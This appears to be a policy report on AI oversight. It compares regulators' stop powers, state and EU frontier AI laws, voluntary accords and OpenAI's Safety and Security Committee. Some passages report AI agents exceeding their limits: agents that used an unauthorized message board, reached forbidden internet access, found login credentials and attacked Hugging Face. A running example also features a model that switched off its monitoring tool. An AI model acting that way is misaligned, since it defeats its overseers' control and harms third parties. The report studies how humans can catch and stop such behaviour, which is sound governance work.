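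In the eight-week example, delaying a model with a 50% chance of being high-risk is worth $525 million to society on average (half of the $1.2 billion gain from delaying a high-risk model, minus half of the $150 million loss from delaying a low-risk one), but a regulator that waits for proof of danger would allow the release.

Putting the burden on the company would also delay low-risk models. About eight out of nine models just above the example's one-in-nine threshold for delay would turn out to be low-risk. Merrell knew what kind of study would answer Kelsey's question, but AI developers may not know what evidence would show that a model is safe. A regulator could keep asking for more evidence without saying how much would be enough. It should therefore have to list the gaps in the evidence in writing, as the FDA did, and the company should be able to appeal.

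Kelsey also had practical advantages. A letter declaring the application incomplete was routine and took little effort, so she did not have to persuade her superiors to take a dramatic step. It is much harder to shut down a reactor or refuse to certify a flagship airliner on incomplete evidence. The drug was not yet on the American market, so no patients depended on it and no sales would stop. Her colleagues found problems independently, and her superiors did not overrule her.

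These points favor having the regulator decide before an AI model is released and making a hold a routine step. They also suggest giving experts in different fields the right to hold a release independently. The FDA's example is less helpful for a model already in use, because the regulator then has to interrupt something customers rely on.

### Regulators with two jobs

A regulator may hesitate because its job also includes promoting the industry. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. After heavy criticism, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over safety regulation in 1975, with safety as its primary focus (Schaefer 2002, *Regulating the NRC*). The FAA had a similar dual role until Congress removed its duty to promote aviation in 1996.

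The regulators still considered companies' costs after these reforms. The NRC was trying to reduce unnecessary burdens when it made its decision on Davis-Besse, more than 25 years after the split. The FAA let Boeing omit a modern crew-alerting system from the 737 MAX partly because installing it would be expensive. Some experts think the system might have reduced the pilots' confusion. In the 2020 survey, many FAA safety staff believed that senior leaders cared too much about industry's business goals.

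A regulator has to consider costs, because safety alone would justify banning all flying. But it is hard for one official to weigh a certain cost to the company against an uncertain danger to the public, because the company will keep reminding him of the cost. One remedy is for safety staff to decide first, in writing and without considering costs, whether the company has met the standard. A more senior official who then allowed an exception because of the cost would have to sign it and publish his reasons. Meserve maintained that the NRC's staff did consider safety first, but they recorded so little at the time that outsiders could not check.

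It is still worthwhile to have separate agencies promote AI and regulate its safety. An agency with a legal duty to promote AI could defend a lenient decision as part of that duty, and a court might agree. An agency responsible only for safety would need another justification. But a government that wants its country to lead in AI can still influence the regulator's decisions through the regulator's budget, appointments and performance goals.

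### What inquiries leave out

After a disaster, people tend to see the danger as more obvious than it was at the time. Meserve accused his inspector general of this hindsight bias when he called the report "Monday-morning quarterbacking". One safeguard is to rely on what people wrote before the accident. The 2015 question about the sensor is good evidence because its author could not have known about the crashes.

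Even documents written before an accident can mislead, because investigators choose which ones to quote. The House investigators received about 600,000 pages of records, so they were likely to find some warnings that proved correct. Nobody has counted the warnings that proved groundless. A safety officer at an AI company has to judge warnings before she knows which will prove correct.

The survey of Boeing's representatives, in which 39% said they felt pressure, raises a similar problem. To judge whether pressure helped cause the crashes, we would need the same survey from programs whose planes were safe. If 39% felt pressure there too, pressure alone would not explain why this plane was different. Experts also disagree about whether a stricter process would have helped. Those interviewed by a committee set up by the Transportation Department said that certifying the MAX as an entirely new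 aircraft would not have made it safer, but a Boeing engineer who worked on the plane called that conclusion "utterly incorrect".

Inquiries also suffer from selection bias, because officials rarely investigate a decision that ended well. In May 2017 Boeing suspended test flights of the 737 MAX after its engine supplier reported possibly defective parts, and sent back about 30 engines for inspection. Boeing made its first delivery to an airline within a week. The House report covers the episode in one paragraph, but if the parts had failed in flight, investigators would have studied the emails about them.

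Suppose 100 plants ask to postpone an inspection by seven weeks, the regulator agrees every time, and one of the delays leads to an accident. An inquiry into that plant would find that the regulator gave in to the owner, but the regulator did the same for the other 99. To judge the policy, we would need to know what all the delays saved and how much damage the accident did, which we can't learn from the one accident.

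The thalidomide case has the opposite bias, because drawing lessons only from it would make every delay look wise. We know that Kelsey was right because children in other countries suffered the harm she feared. When a regulator holds back a safe and useful medicine, patients may suffer too, but nobody can easily tell which of them would have recovered sooner with it. Such delays seldom lead to an inquiry or make the officials responsible famous.

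An AI regulator could reduce both biases by keeping a record of every request to stop work, including those that managers refused. For each request, the safety team would write down in advance what harm it feared and how likely it thought that harm was, and the managers would estimate the cost of waiting. Investigators could later compare these forecasts with what happened, whether or not there was an accident. There are only about 20 major releases a year, so investigators could review them all.

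## What AI laws and agreements require of developers

The frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois make large developers publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents. The European Union's AI Act also lets a regulator take a model off the market. None of the three state laws requires a developer to record requests to stop work, or gives a safety officer the power to enforce such a request. Other arrangements, including a White House accord and agreements to admit outside assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI, depend on the companies' consent.

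### Four laws and five questions

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and puts most duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The law followed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Lawmakers dropped proposals for third-party audits and for a "kill switch" on some AI systems, according to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*.

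*California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that the law became weaker after the technology industry lobbied against it. By Carpenter and Moss's test, this would be capture only if the lobbying caused the change and moved the law away from the public interest. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 because he thought it judged models by their size without adequately considering whether they were used in high-risk settings.

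New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and in March 2026 signed an amendment that replaced its main text. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, takes effect on the same day, but it does not require developers to publish a framework or undergo an audit until January 1, 2028.

The three state laws share most of their wording. All define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model helps someone make a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control.

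The EU AI Act's duties for providers of general-purpose models began to apply on August 2, 2025. Providers of the most capable models must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), whose safety and security chapter Samwald, Bengio and colleagues drafted, describes one way to comply. A company may reject the Code and show another way that it complies with the Act. The European Commission's enforcement powers, which include recalling models, were due to start on August 2, 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

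| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must a named person or body be responsible for safety? | No; the developer describes its own governance | No; it names contacts for official inquiries | No, but an auditor assesses the senior staff in charge | The Code asks the developer to assign responsibilities |
| Can that person stop anything? | Only if the company allows it | Only if the company allows it | Only if the company allows it | Only if the company allows it |
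| Who checks? | Attorney general; emergency services office reviews incidents | Attorney general; new office in the financial regulator | Yearly private auditor; attorney general; emergency agency | European Commission |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
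| Can the regulator order a halt? | No | No | No | Yes; it can require a company to withdraw or recall a model |

None of these laws creates an officer with powers like a ship master's. However, an agreement with two states gives OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee legally binding stop power.

New York and Illinois come closest to requiring a licence. New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* forbids large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. But the statement mainly lists the company's addresses, large owners and contacts, and the law doesn't require the model to be safe before the developer can file. A developer that fails to file owes a penalty of $1,000 a day.

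The EU's power to withdraw a model is much stronger, but the AI Act doesn't require the Commission to approve a model before its release. The Commission may therefore have to withdraw a product that customers already use.

### The eight-week example under these laws

Suppose SB 53 applies to the developer in the eight-week example, whose model switched off a monitoring tool for unknown reasons. The developer must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results by the day it releases the model. The law doesn't require it to publish any earlier, so customers might not learn about the fault until the model is on sale. The summary would change the developer's decision only if the developer expected to lose more than $610 million in business because of it.

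The fault might also be a "critical safety incident", which the company must report. One kind occurs when a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test meant to provoke such behavior and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Because nobody knows why this model switched off the tool, the company could argue that the model wasn't deceptive or that the risk was not materially higher.

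If the company accepted that the fault was an incident, it would have 15 days to report it in California and 72 hours in New York or Illinois. Officials would review the report, but these laws don't let them delay the release. Other incidents may not be reportable. For example, the theft of a model's weights counts as a reportable incident only if it leads to death or injury.

The fines are far too small to offset this. To outweigh a $610 million gain under New York's scale, the company would have to expect to pay the maximum for at least 205 violations. The attorney general would also have to identify a violation before seeking any fine, and releasing a risky model isn't one in itself.

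In the EU, a company with $50 billion in annual sales faces a maximum fine of $1.5 billion. It would wait if it thought its chance of paying that maximum was more than about 41%. Companies can't yet estimate that chance from experience because the Commission's power to impose such fines is so new.

### When a company writes its own rules

SB 53 requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. This makes a company's promises legally binding, but the company decides what to promise. The framework must cover ten subjects, such as how the developer sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities and how it protects model weights. The law doesn't set those thresholds or a limit on acceptable risk.

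The company can also change its framework, but must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. Suppose the framework in the eight-week example required the company to explain any monitoring failure before a release. The text doesn't clearly prevent the company from deleting that rule on Monday, releasing the model on Tuesday and publishing the new framework four weeks later. The attorney general might argue that the change was a sham, but would have to persuade a court.

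The law also gives a careful company a reason to promise less. Suppose one developer promises to delay any release until it has explained every unexpected test result, while another promises only to consider such results in a broad review. If both release a model with an unexplained fault, only the first has clearly broken its framework, so it faces the greater legal risk.

OpenAI now has two frameworks. On May 28, 2026, it published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet "baseline legal requirements", and it identifies this document as its framework under SB 53. OpenAI (2026) says its older Preparedness Framework remains its main approach to severe risks and includes practices that go beyond the law.

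If OpenAI broke a promise that appears only in the older document, it could argue that it had still complied with the law. California's attorney general could reply that the older document also fits SB 53's broad definition of a framework, which covers documented protocols for managing catastrophic risks. If OpenAI had misled the public, the attorney general could also invoke SB 53's ban on materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages those risks.

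The new framework gives OpenAI considerable freedom. OpenAI may sell a model if its remaining risk is within "acceptable levels", and it decides whether a model has crossed a threshold through a "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". The second of its three tiers for loss of control describes a model that can reliably avoid detection across a variety of tests, so a model that switched off a monitoring tool a few times might not reach that tier. OpenAI calls most of these tiers "exploratory" and expects they may change substantially.

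Other commitments are easier to check. OpenAI commits to test covered models before deployment and to write down why it considers the risks acceptable, including when that reasoning might no longer hold. It also says it has treated some models as dangerous when it couldn't rule out that they had crossed a threshold. This puts the burden of proof on the company, as the FDA did with Merrell. An attorney general could easily find out whether OpenAI had written a justification, but proving that its judgment was wrong would be much harder.

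### The case for laws of this kind

Self-written frameworks are flexible. A developer can add a test as soon as researchers discover a new danger, while a legislature might take a year or more to amend a statute. With a fixed list of tests, companies could spend weeks on an obsolete risk and overlook a newer one. Small and large developers could also have to use the same method, even if it suited neither of them.

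They also let a state act quickly. Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, and it took effect three months later. The major developers already had safety frameworks, so California could pass the law without first agreeing on technical standards, completely defining a safe model, or creating an expert agency.

The third advantage is that officials get more information. The California legislature found that not all developers reported their safety practices consistently enough to protect the public. Under SB 53, officials can learn about incidents and compare how developers describe their risks. New York's new office can require additional reports by regulation, without another vote in the legislature. It charges its costs to the developers. California must review each year whether its definitions still cover the right companies.

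Disclosure requirements can give legislators the information to write stricter and better targeted laws later. They also make concealment riskier now. Boeing's representatives often broke no rule by keeping quiet, but a developer that publishes a misleading account of its test results violates SB 53. Short and Toffel's findings on self-policing suggest that such laws can help if someone checks whether developers comply.

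It is less clear how much SB 53 has changed at the leading companies because, according to the law's findings, the major developers had "already voluntarily established" safety frameworks. The strongest evidence of its effect would be a developer keeping an expensive promise that it would otherwise have abandoned.

OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (June 2026) proposes a federal framework built on what the state laws have in common. OpenAI may support these laws because they require little of it, or because it would rather follow one set of rules than several. Either way, a federal law that copied the state laws would still let developers choose their own thresholds.

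### Models that never go on sale

The three state laws define "deploy" as making a model available to someone outside the company. A developer that uses a model only for its own research therefore doesn't have to publish the report that accompanies a release. If the developer in the eight-week example agreed to delay the release, its staff could still use the model throughout the delay.

The laws place some requirements on internal use. In its framework, a developer must describe how it assesses the risks, including the risk that a model will get around oversight, and how it reviews them before using a model extensively. It must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. These summaries are confidential, which protects trade secrets but prevents outsiders from questioning them.

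Major models appear about every 110 days, so a developer that sends a summary every three months could start using a new model just after sending one and be working on its successor before sending the next. In California the company can specify another reasonable schedule in writing, while New York's office must agree to any alternative. A summary can also include only what the company has understood by then. An honest summary from OpenAI in June 2026 could have left out the unauthorized agent traffic that the company didn't understand until July.

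OpenAI's new framework covers internally used models only "in some cases", when they might get around oversight. That follows the wording of SB 53, which gives this risk as an example but asks developers to manage catastrophic risk from internal use in general. The Code's *Statement from the Chairs and Vice-Chairs*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, says the EU's strictest duties apply to providers of the most advanced models on the EU market. A model that a company never offers there may therefore escape them.

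A state could close much of this gap by requiring a report before a company first gives a new model broad access to the company's own systems, as well as before a sale. The requirement would need a clear trigger, such as letting the model run code without human approval. Under the laws' existing phrase, "use it extensively internally", each company decides for itself when its use counts as extensive.

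### Protection for employees who report

Since outsiders see little of a developer's internal work, employees may be the first to warn the state. SB 53 forbids developers from punishing a "covered employee" for reporting a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law. The employee can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to investigate.

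Unlike the nuclear rule, this protects an AI safety officer who reports a sufficiently serious danger even if her company has not broken any rules. If she shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must provide clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. A court can also intervene before the case ends, and must consider whether other employees might otherwise be afraid to speak up.

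But the definition covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. An engineer in another department who finds a dangerous result may not be covered. California's general whistleblower law still protects that engineer when reporting a violation, but it may not apply in the hardest case, where the danger breaks no law.

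SB 53 protects the officer for reporting but gives her no right to stop the work. If she reported a model and also refused to approve it, the company could claim that it dismissed her for the refusal, and SB 53 might not protect her. The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section.

Large developers in California must also let covered employees report concerns anonymously inside the company. They must update the employee who reported every month and tell their officers and directors about the reports at least once a quarter, except any officer or director accused in the report. This makes it harder for executives to claim that nobody told them. However, the employee would get only one or two updates during an eight-week dispute, and executives are free to reject the warning.

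### Auditors required by law

Illinois goes further than California and New York by requiring a yearly independent audit. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor must have access to unredacted documents and all other materials reasonably necessary for the audit. The developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking.

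The auditor must state whether the developer has substantially complied and explain any material deviations. The report must also assess how the developer has chosen and empowered the senior staff responsible for compliance. This is the closest any of the three state laws comes to examining an internal safety authority. An auditor could find that the head of safety has no power to delay a release, but the Act doesn't require the company to grant that power.

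Any weakness in the framework therefore weakens the audit too. If a developer promises only a "holistic" review and carries one out, an honest auditor may have to report that the developer complied. The audit is also yearly, so an auditor might not discover a skipped test until the model had been on sale for months.

Under Illinois's law, the developer chooses and pays the auditor, as plants did under Gujarat's old system. The law forbids the developer and auditor from having a financial interest in each other and bars payments that depend on the audit's result. These rules prevent an obvious bribe, but the auditor may still hope for next year's contract. The developer must publish a redacted report within 30 days of receiving it, and the copy it gives the state on request may also contain redactions. Those redactions would make it hard for officials to check whether a lenient auditor had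 overlooked something important.

Governor Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on September 9, 2026. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) describes SB 813 as a framework for organizations that verify AI systems, while AB 1405 sets standards for auditors' independence and creates a public registry. California must establish the registry by January 1, 2029, after which unregistered auditors may not carry out the audits AB 1405 covers. These laws regulate the organizations and auditors that check AI systems, but SB 53 does not require frontier developers to hire them.

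OpenAI supported both bills. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because they would create a separate Californian system while national and international standards were still developing. The concern is reasonable if companies must repeat similar audits in several states. Connecticut and Virginia already have comparable laws, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). Illinois offers one solution by accepting compliance with a federal law that is at least as strict as its own and that the state has designated as equivalent.

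### The White House accord

There is no comparable federal law, but on September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that President Trump called the one-page document "morally binding". The accord calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Amodei signed it but called it only "a start".

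The companies agreed to have independent auditors assess whether their systems work as the designers intended, and to try to stop their AI from hacking other systems (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). The audits would cover the monitoring fault in the eight-week example, but an auditor could report the fault without deciding whether the company should delay the release.

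The original accord had no deadlines. On December 3 the White House published some that it had agreed with the companies, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out:

- By December 31, 2026, each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls.
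- By January 31, 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls. It will also aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

All of these commitments are voluntary. Auditors have no deadline to finish, and the board meeting is only an aim. The accord sets no fine for missing a date and gives the government no power to stop a model. But it mentions possible future laws or regulations, which may give the companies some reason to cooperate.

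Evidence from banks suggests that the new teams and committees may achieve little by themselves, and that a board committee may help only if it meets often. An AI company could meet the January deadline with a single meeting. The "minimum internal standards" have the same problem as a self-written framework, since each company can decide its own minimum.

Meeting the deadlines could still be useful. An internal team can find problems that nobody had looked for, and an auditor can tell the board about them. A company that falsely claimed in public to have put its safety controls in place might also violate SB 53's ban on misleading statements about managing catastrophic risk. California could then penalize the false statement, but it couldn't enforce the accord itself, and a company that openly withdrew from the accord would not be making a false statement.

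### Assessors inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI have each let outside assessors work inside the company. In *An update on independent evaluators*, published on October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced that six METR staff had access similar to its employees'. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

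In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. These four organizations test AI models or study how they work. Each examines an agreed set of subjects and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay in publication.

These assessors may see a problem months before a yearly auditor would. They can also talk to staff, and that kind of contact seemed to matter when bank supervisors stopped visiting. OpenAI could also find it harder to win over all four organizations if their subjects overlap. If only one organization can see a test, the others can't tell whether it has overlooked a bad result.

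Neither company has given its assessors the power to stop a release. In the eight-week example, an assessor could warn the managers, who already know about the fault, or publish a report that might embarrass them. The threat of publication could persuade the company to wait. But if OpenAI asked the assessor to delay publication by four weeks and the assessor agreed, the model might go on sale before anyone outside read the report.

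The companies could also end the arrangement, as SE Gyges pointed out about METR before it began. A developer that expelled its assessors during a dispute would attract attention but wouldn't break any of the three state laws. SB 53 probably wouldn't protect the assessors, because it covers employees and they work for outside organizations. Illinois gives its yearly auditor a legal right to see documents. A law could give embedded assessors the same right throughout the year, let them report directly to the state, and forbid developers from removing them without a regulator's consent.

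## OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI can end its arrangement with outside assessors, but its agreement with California requires it to preserve its Safety and Security Committee's power to stop a release. The committee consists of a few directors of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. It is the closest example of a legally binding internal safety authority at an AI developer. To use its power well, the committee has to learn of problems in time to act and be willing to disagree with the company.

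### The nonprofit and the company

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and added a for-profit business in 2019. OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone* restates the organization's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most of what people can, benefits all of humanity. In December 2024, OpenAI proposed to let the business run itself while the nonprofit focused on charitable work in areas such as health care and education.

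State attorneys general supervise charities, so OpenAI had to deal with those of California, where it operates, and Delaware, where it is incorporated. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, which for OpenAI means all of humanity. After the two offices objected, OpenAI changed its restructuring plan so that the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of the business. The business became a public benefit corporation, which has a stated public purpose as well as shareholders.

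The Foundation controls the company through special shares that give it the sole power to appoint directors. Either the Foundation or the other shareholders can remove directors. *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), by Not For Private Gain, a coalition that campaigned against the restructuring, explains that the other shareholders need a two-thirds vote and can remove at most a third of the directors in any twelve months.

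OpenAI (2024) announced the committee in May 2024, before this structure existed. Chief executive Sam Altman helped lead it, and it could only make recommendations to the board. Four months later, OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) announced a committee without Altman, chaired by Zico Kolter, who headed the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman. The committee and the full board could now delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns, but this power rested only on company policy.

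### What OpenAI agreed to

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), signed on October 27, made that power legally binding. In return for OpenAI's commitments, the attorney general agreed not to object to the restructuring.

Under Paragraph 8, the company's charter must require its board to consider only the mission on safety and security issues, and not "the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". The same rule applies to all of the committee's decisions.

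This would make a large difference in the eight-week example. Based only on its own money, the company would delay the model only if the chance of a serious incident were above about 16%. Waiting costs society $600 million, so the public would want a delay if the chance were above about 0.67%. About $400 million of that cost is the company's own profit, which directors must ignore under paragraph 8. If they count only the $200 million that users lose, they would delay the model at any chance above about 0.22%. They would therefore hold back the model with a 2% risk, as the public would want, but also the one with a 0.5% risk, which the public would rather have on time.

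Directors could still use the mission to justify an early release. They might argue that humanity is safer if OpenAI stays ahead of a less careful rival, or that OpenAI needs revenue to build AI that benefits everyone. Paragraph 8 stops them from weighing shareholders' money for its own sake, but a court would struggle to tell whether such an argument was sincere. The OpenAI Charter, which the company must publish, makes the argument harder to use because in it OpenAI commits to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence first, and to help that project instead.

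The wording of the mission matters for the same reason. Gioino (2026) reported in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* that OpenAI removed the word "safely" when it restructured. But the agreement refers to the mission as stated in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, and Delaware's attorney general described that mission as including the safe development of the technology, so a court would probably interpret it as covering safety.

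Paragraph 9 of the agreement keeps the committee in the nonprofit and requires a contract giving it "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security, covering the development and release of models. The right must be consistent with what the committee did before the restructuring. The agreement therefore mainly prevents OpenAI from withdrawing a power the committee already had.

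Under paragraph 10, the committee's chair must sit on the nonprofit's board and not on the company's. He may attend all meetings of the company's board and its committees. He also receives the information the company's directors regularly get, plus anything else they receive about safety and security.

Under paragraph 11, the strongest provision, the committee can require OpenAI to reduce a risk, and can halt a release even when the model is within the company's own risk thresholds. A vague or lenient threshold therefore doesn't prevent the committee from acting. In the eight-week example, it could stop the release solely because nobody could explain why the model had switched off its monitoring tool.

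The company must also give the nonprofit the staff, research and access to models it reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, paragraph 13 lets the nonprofit's board decide. This comes close to the secure funding that Rosenbacke and colleagues want for supervisors.

Under paragraph 24, disputes over the agreement go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. Neither side can end it without the other's written consent. OpenAI must notify the attorney general before any material change to the committee's authority. Senior company staff must be available to meet with his office every quarter, and members of a separate nonprofit board committee must be available twice a year.

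The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), published a day later, lists matching conditions. They require directors to consider only the mission, keep the committee's chair off the company's board, and include the power to halt releases. OpenAI must also give Delaware advance notice of significant changes to its governance. Unlike the bank examiners who take turns, the two attorneys general can each act at any time, so OpenAI would have to satisfy both.

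### What the agreement leaves open

The California agreement sets no penalty for breaking it. If the company released a model that the committee had stopped, the attorney general could ask the court to enforce the agreement, and might also use his general powers over charities. A court order could be more effective than a fine if it came before the release. But he would need to know about the dispute, and the agreement doesn't require anyone to tell him. He can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense only to review major transactions, such as a change of control, so he would have to pay for his own advice on whether a model was dangerous.

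The committee's approval right is in a contract between the nonprofit and the company. The committee isn't a party to that contract, so it has no clear way to enforce it. If the company broke the contract, the nonprofit's board would normally decide whether to sue, and most of that board's members also sit on the company's board.

The agreement names Kolter as the first chair but sets no term and doesn't limit the reasons for replacing him. His colleagues on the nonprofit's board could choose another chair, as long as that person wasn't also a director of the company. Kolter is a university professor, so he probably has less to lose by objecting than an employee whose wealth is in OpenAI shares, but a later chair's circumstances may be different.

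The agreement also doesn't define "safety and security". It treats the committee's own decisions as safety matters, which suggests a broad scope, but leaves the details to a board document from September 2024 and the new contract. Not For Private Gain (2026) points out that OpenAI has published neither, and asks, for example, whether the committee reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon.

Outsiders also can't tell whether the committee must examine and approve every model before it goes on sale or can only object. If it can only object, a model its members never examine goes on sale anyway. A legislature copying this arrangement would have to choose between the two rules.

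### Two requests for delay

Testifying on May 12, 2026, in *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's restructuring, Kolter described how the committee had used its power. According to the transcript that Not For Private Gain quotes, the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models". In many other cases it had asked for more information before its final review, which also caused a delay. Kolter said that nobody had pushed back.

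Kolter's court testimony is evidence that the committee has power in practice as well as on paper. It also fits Aghion and Tirole's distinction between formal and real authority, since the committee could get results by asking questions as well as by using its right to decide.

But the lack of pushback has several possible explanations. Managers may have accepted the committee's authority, or the delays may have been too short to cost the company much. The committee may also have avoided requests it expected managers to resist. To tell these explanations apart, we would need to know which models it delayed, for how long, and what the company lost by waiting. Not For Private Gain calls the testimony encouraging but notes that OpenAI hasn't disclosed when or why the committee acted.

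The dates of the two requests matter because the committee has been able to delay releases since September 2024, more than a year before the agreement. If both requests came before October 2025, they are evidence of voluntary restraint and little evidence of what the attorneys general achieved. It would also help to know whether the committee had any part in holding back GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, four months after Kolter testified.

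### The warnings before July 2026

The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents tested whether warnings would reach anyone with the power to stop the work. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), but the entries for June 27 and July 7 come from Not For Private Gain, which cites OpenAI's documents.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew or found out |
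|---|---|---|
| Late May | Staff saw an agent using an unauthorized message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | One internal team |
| June 27 | Staff linked suspicious activity to a cybersecurity test but advised that they did not need to stop it | The staff responding to the activity |
| July 5 | OpenAI opened a security incident after agents overloaded an internal service | Leaders of the response, who did not know about the message board |
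| July 7 | OpenAI resumed the tests | |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announced that someone had broken into its systems | The public |
| July 19–20 | An alert led OpenAI to connect its agents to the attack | OpenAI's security staff |
| July 21 | OpenAI announced its involvement | Hugging Face and the public |

Nearly eight weeks passed between the first warning and the alert that led OpenAI to discover what its agents had done. That is about as long as the safety team in the running example wanted for its tests. OpenAI accepts that it should have responded faster to some early signals and that weaknesses in how staff passed on warnings contributed to the incident.

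OpenAI's August account doesn't mention the committee. On July 24, Fortune (2026) quoted a spokesperson as saying that the committee was overseeing the company's review, and OpenAI published its technical report a month later, as promised. But the committee's role after the attack doesn't show whether anyone had informed it beforehand. Not For Private Gain asks OpenAI to disclose this and anything the committee did in response to the earlier warnings.

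If the committee didn't know, its chair's right to information may have been of little use. Kolter is entitled to what the company's directors receive, but the people handling the July 5 incident hadn't heard about the message board themselves, so they could hardly have told the directors about it. The right helps if managers inform the directors but bypass him, but not if a warning never leaves the team that noticed it.

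Another problem is that the model mainly responsible was for internal use only, so there was no release to halt, and the committee would have needed to stop a test instead. Paragraph 9 covers the development of models as well as their release, so the committee may well have had that power, but that depends on the contract, which OpenAI hasn't published.

The committee also had little time. OpenAI restarted the tests two days after opening the July 5 incident, and by July 10 the agents had found login credentials for Hugging Face. Part-time directors couldn't reliably learn of a problem, meet and decide within five days. They would have needed to let someone on duty pause the work before consulting them.

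OpenAI has since moved in this direction. For the most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Unresolved doubt therefore leads to a pause, as it does with the FDA's letters about incomplete applications. The company is also writing clearer rules on who can stop work and who can approve restarting it. These rules would help the committee more if they required staff to tell it about every severe alert and to get its approval before restarting work after the worst ones.

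*Not For Private Gain* rates OpenAI as "potentially noncompliant" with the rule that directors consider only the mission, partly because of this incident. The incident is good evidence of poor monitoring but weak evidence that directors put money first, since staff might have let the tests continue because they misunderstood the warnings. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* says the company first saw the attack mainly as a security problem and only later understood the role of the models' own behavior. To establish a breach, the attorney general would need records of what the directors knew and how they made decisions. In November, California sued OpenAI over the attack.

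### Who keeps the committee informed

The committee relies heavily on the company for information. Under the 2024 arrangement, OpenAI's leaders brief the committee on the safety tests for major releases, and it regularly meets staff from the safety and security teams. Caputo's concern about relying on people chosen by the chief executive therefore still applies.

Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit employs anyone to help oversee the company, and argues that part-time directors can't do the work alone. The nonprofit made its first full-time hires only in March 2026, and the ones it announced were for grants and general operations. As of September it had no chief executive. The criticism is based on what OpenAI has disclosed, so the committee may have help that outsiders don't know about. If it does, OpenAI could answer the criticism by saying how many staff the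 committee has.

The coalition also quotes Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards. When asked in court whether the nonprofit had staff for AI safety research, he replied that the company "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". The coalition thinks his answer conflicts with the nonprofit's duty to oversee safety. But Taylor was answering a question about research, so he may not have meant to describe the committee's role.

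In August 2026, *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. OpenAI replied, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and said that research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. The *Financial Times* didn't withdraw its report.

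Constantin and OpenAI agree that senior staff in different teams are now responsible for different risks. Constantin argues that no single team sees all of the risks, while OpenAI's answer implies that Jain does. This makes it more important to the committee that Jain passes on what the teams find, because a fault that looks minor to the cybersecurity staff could be serious in combination with something another team has noticed.

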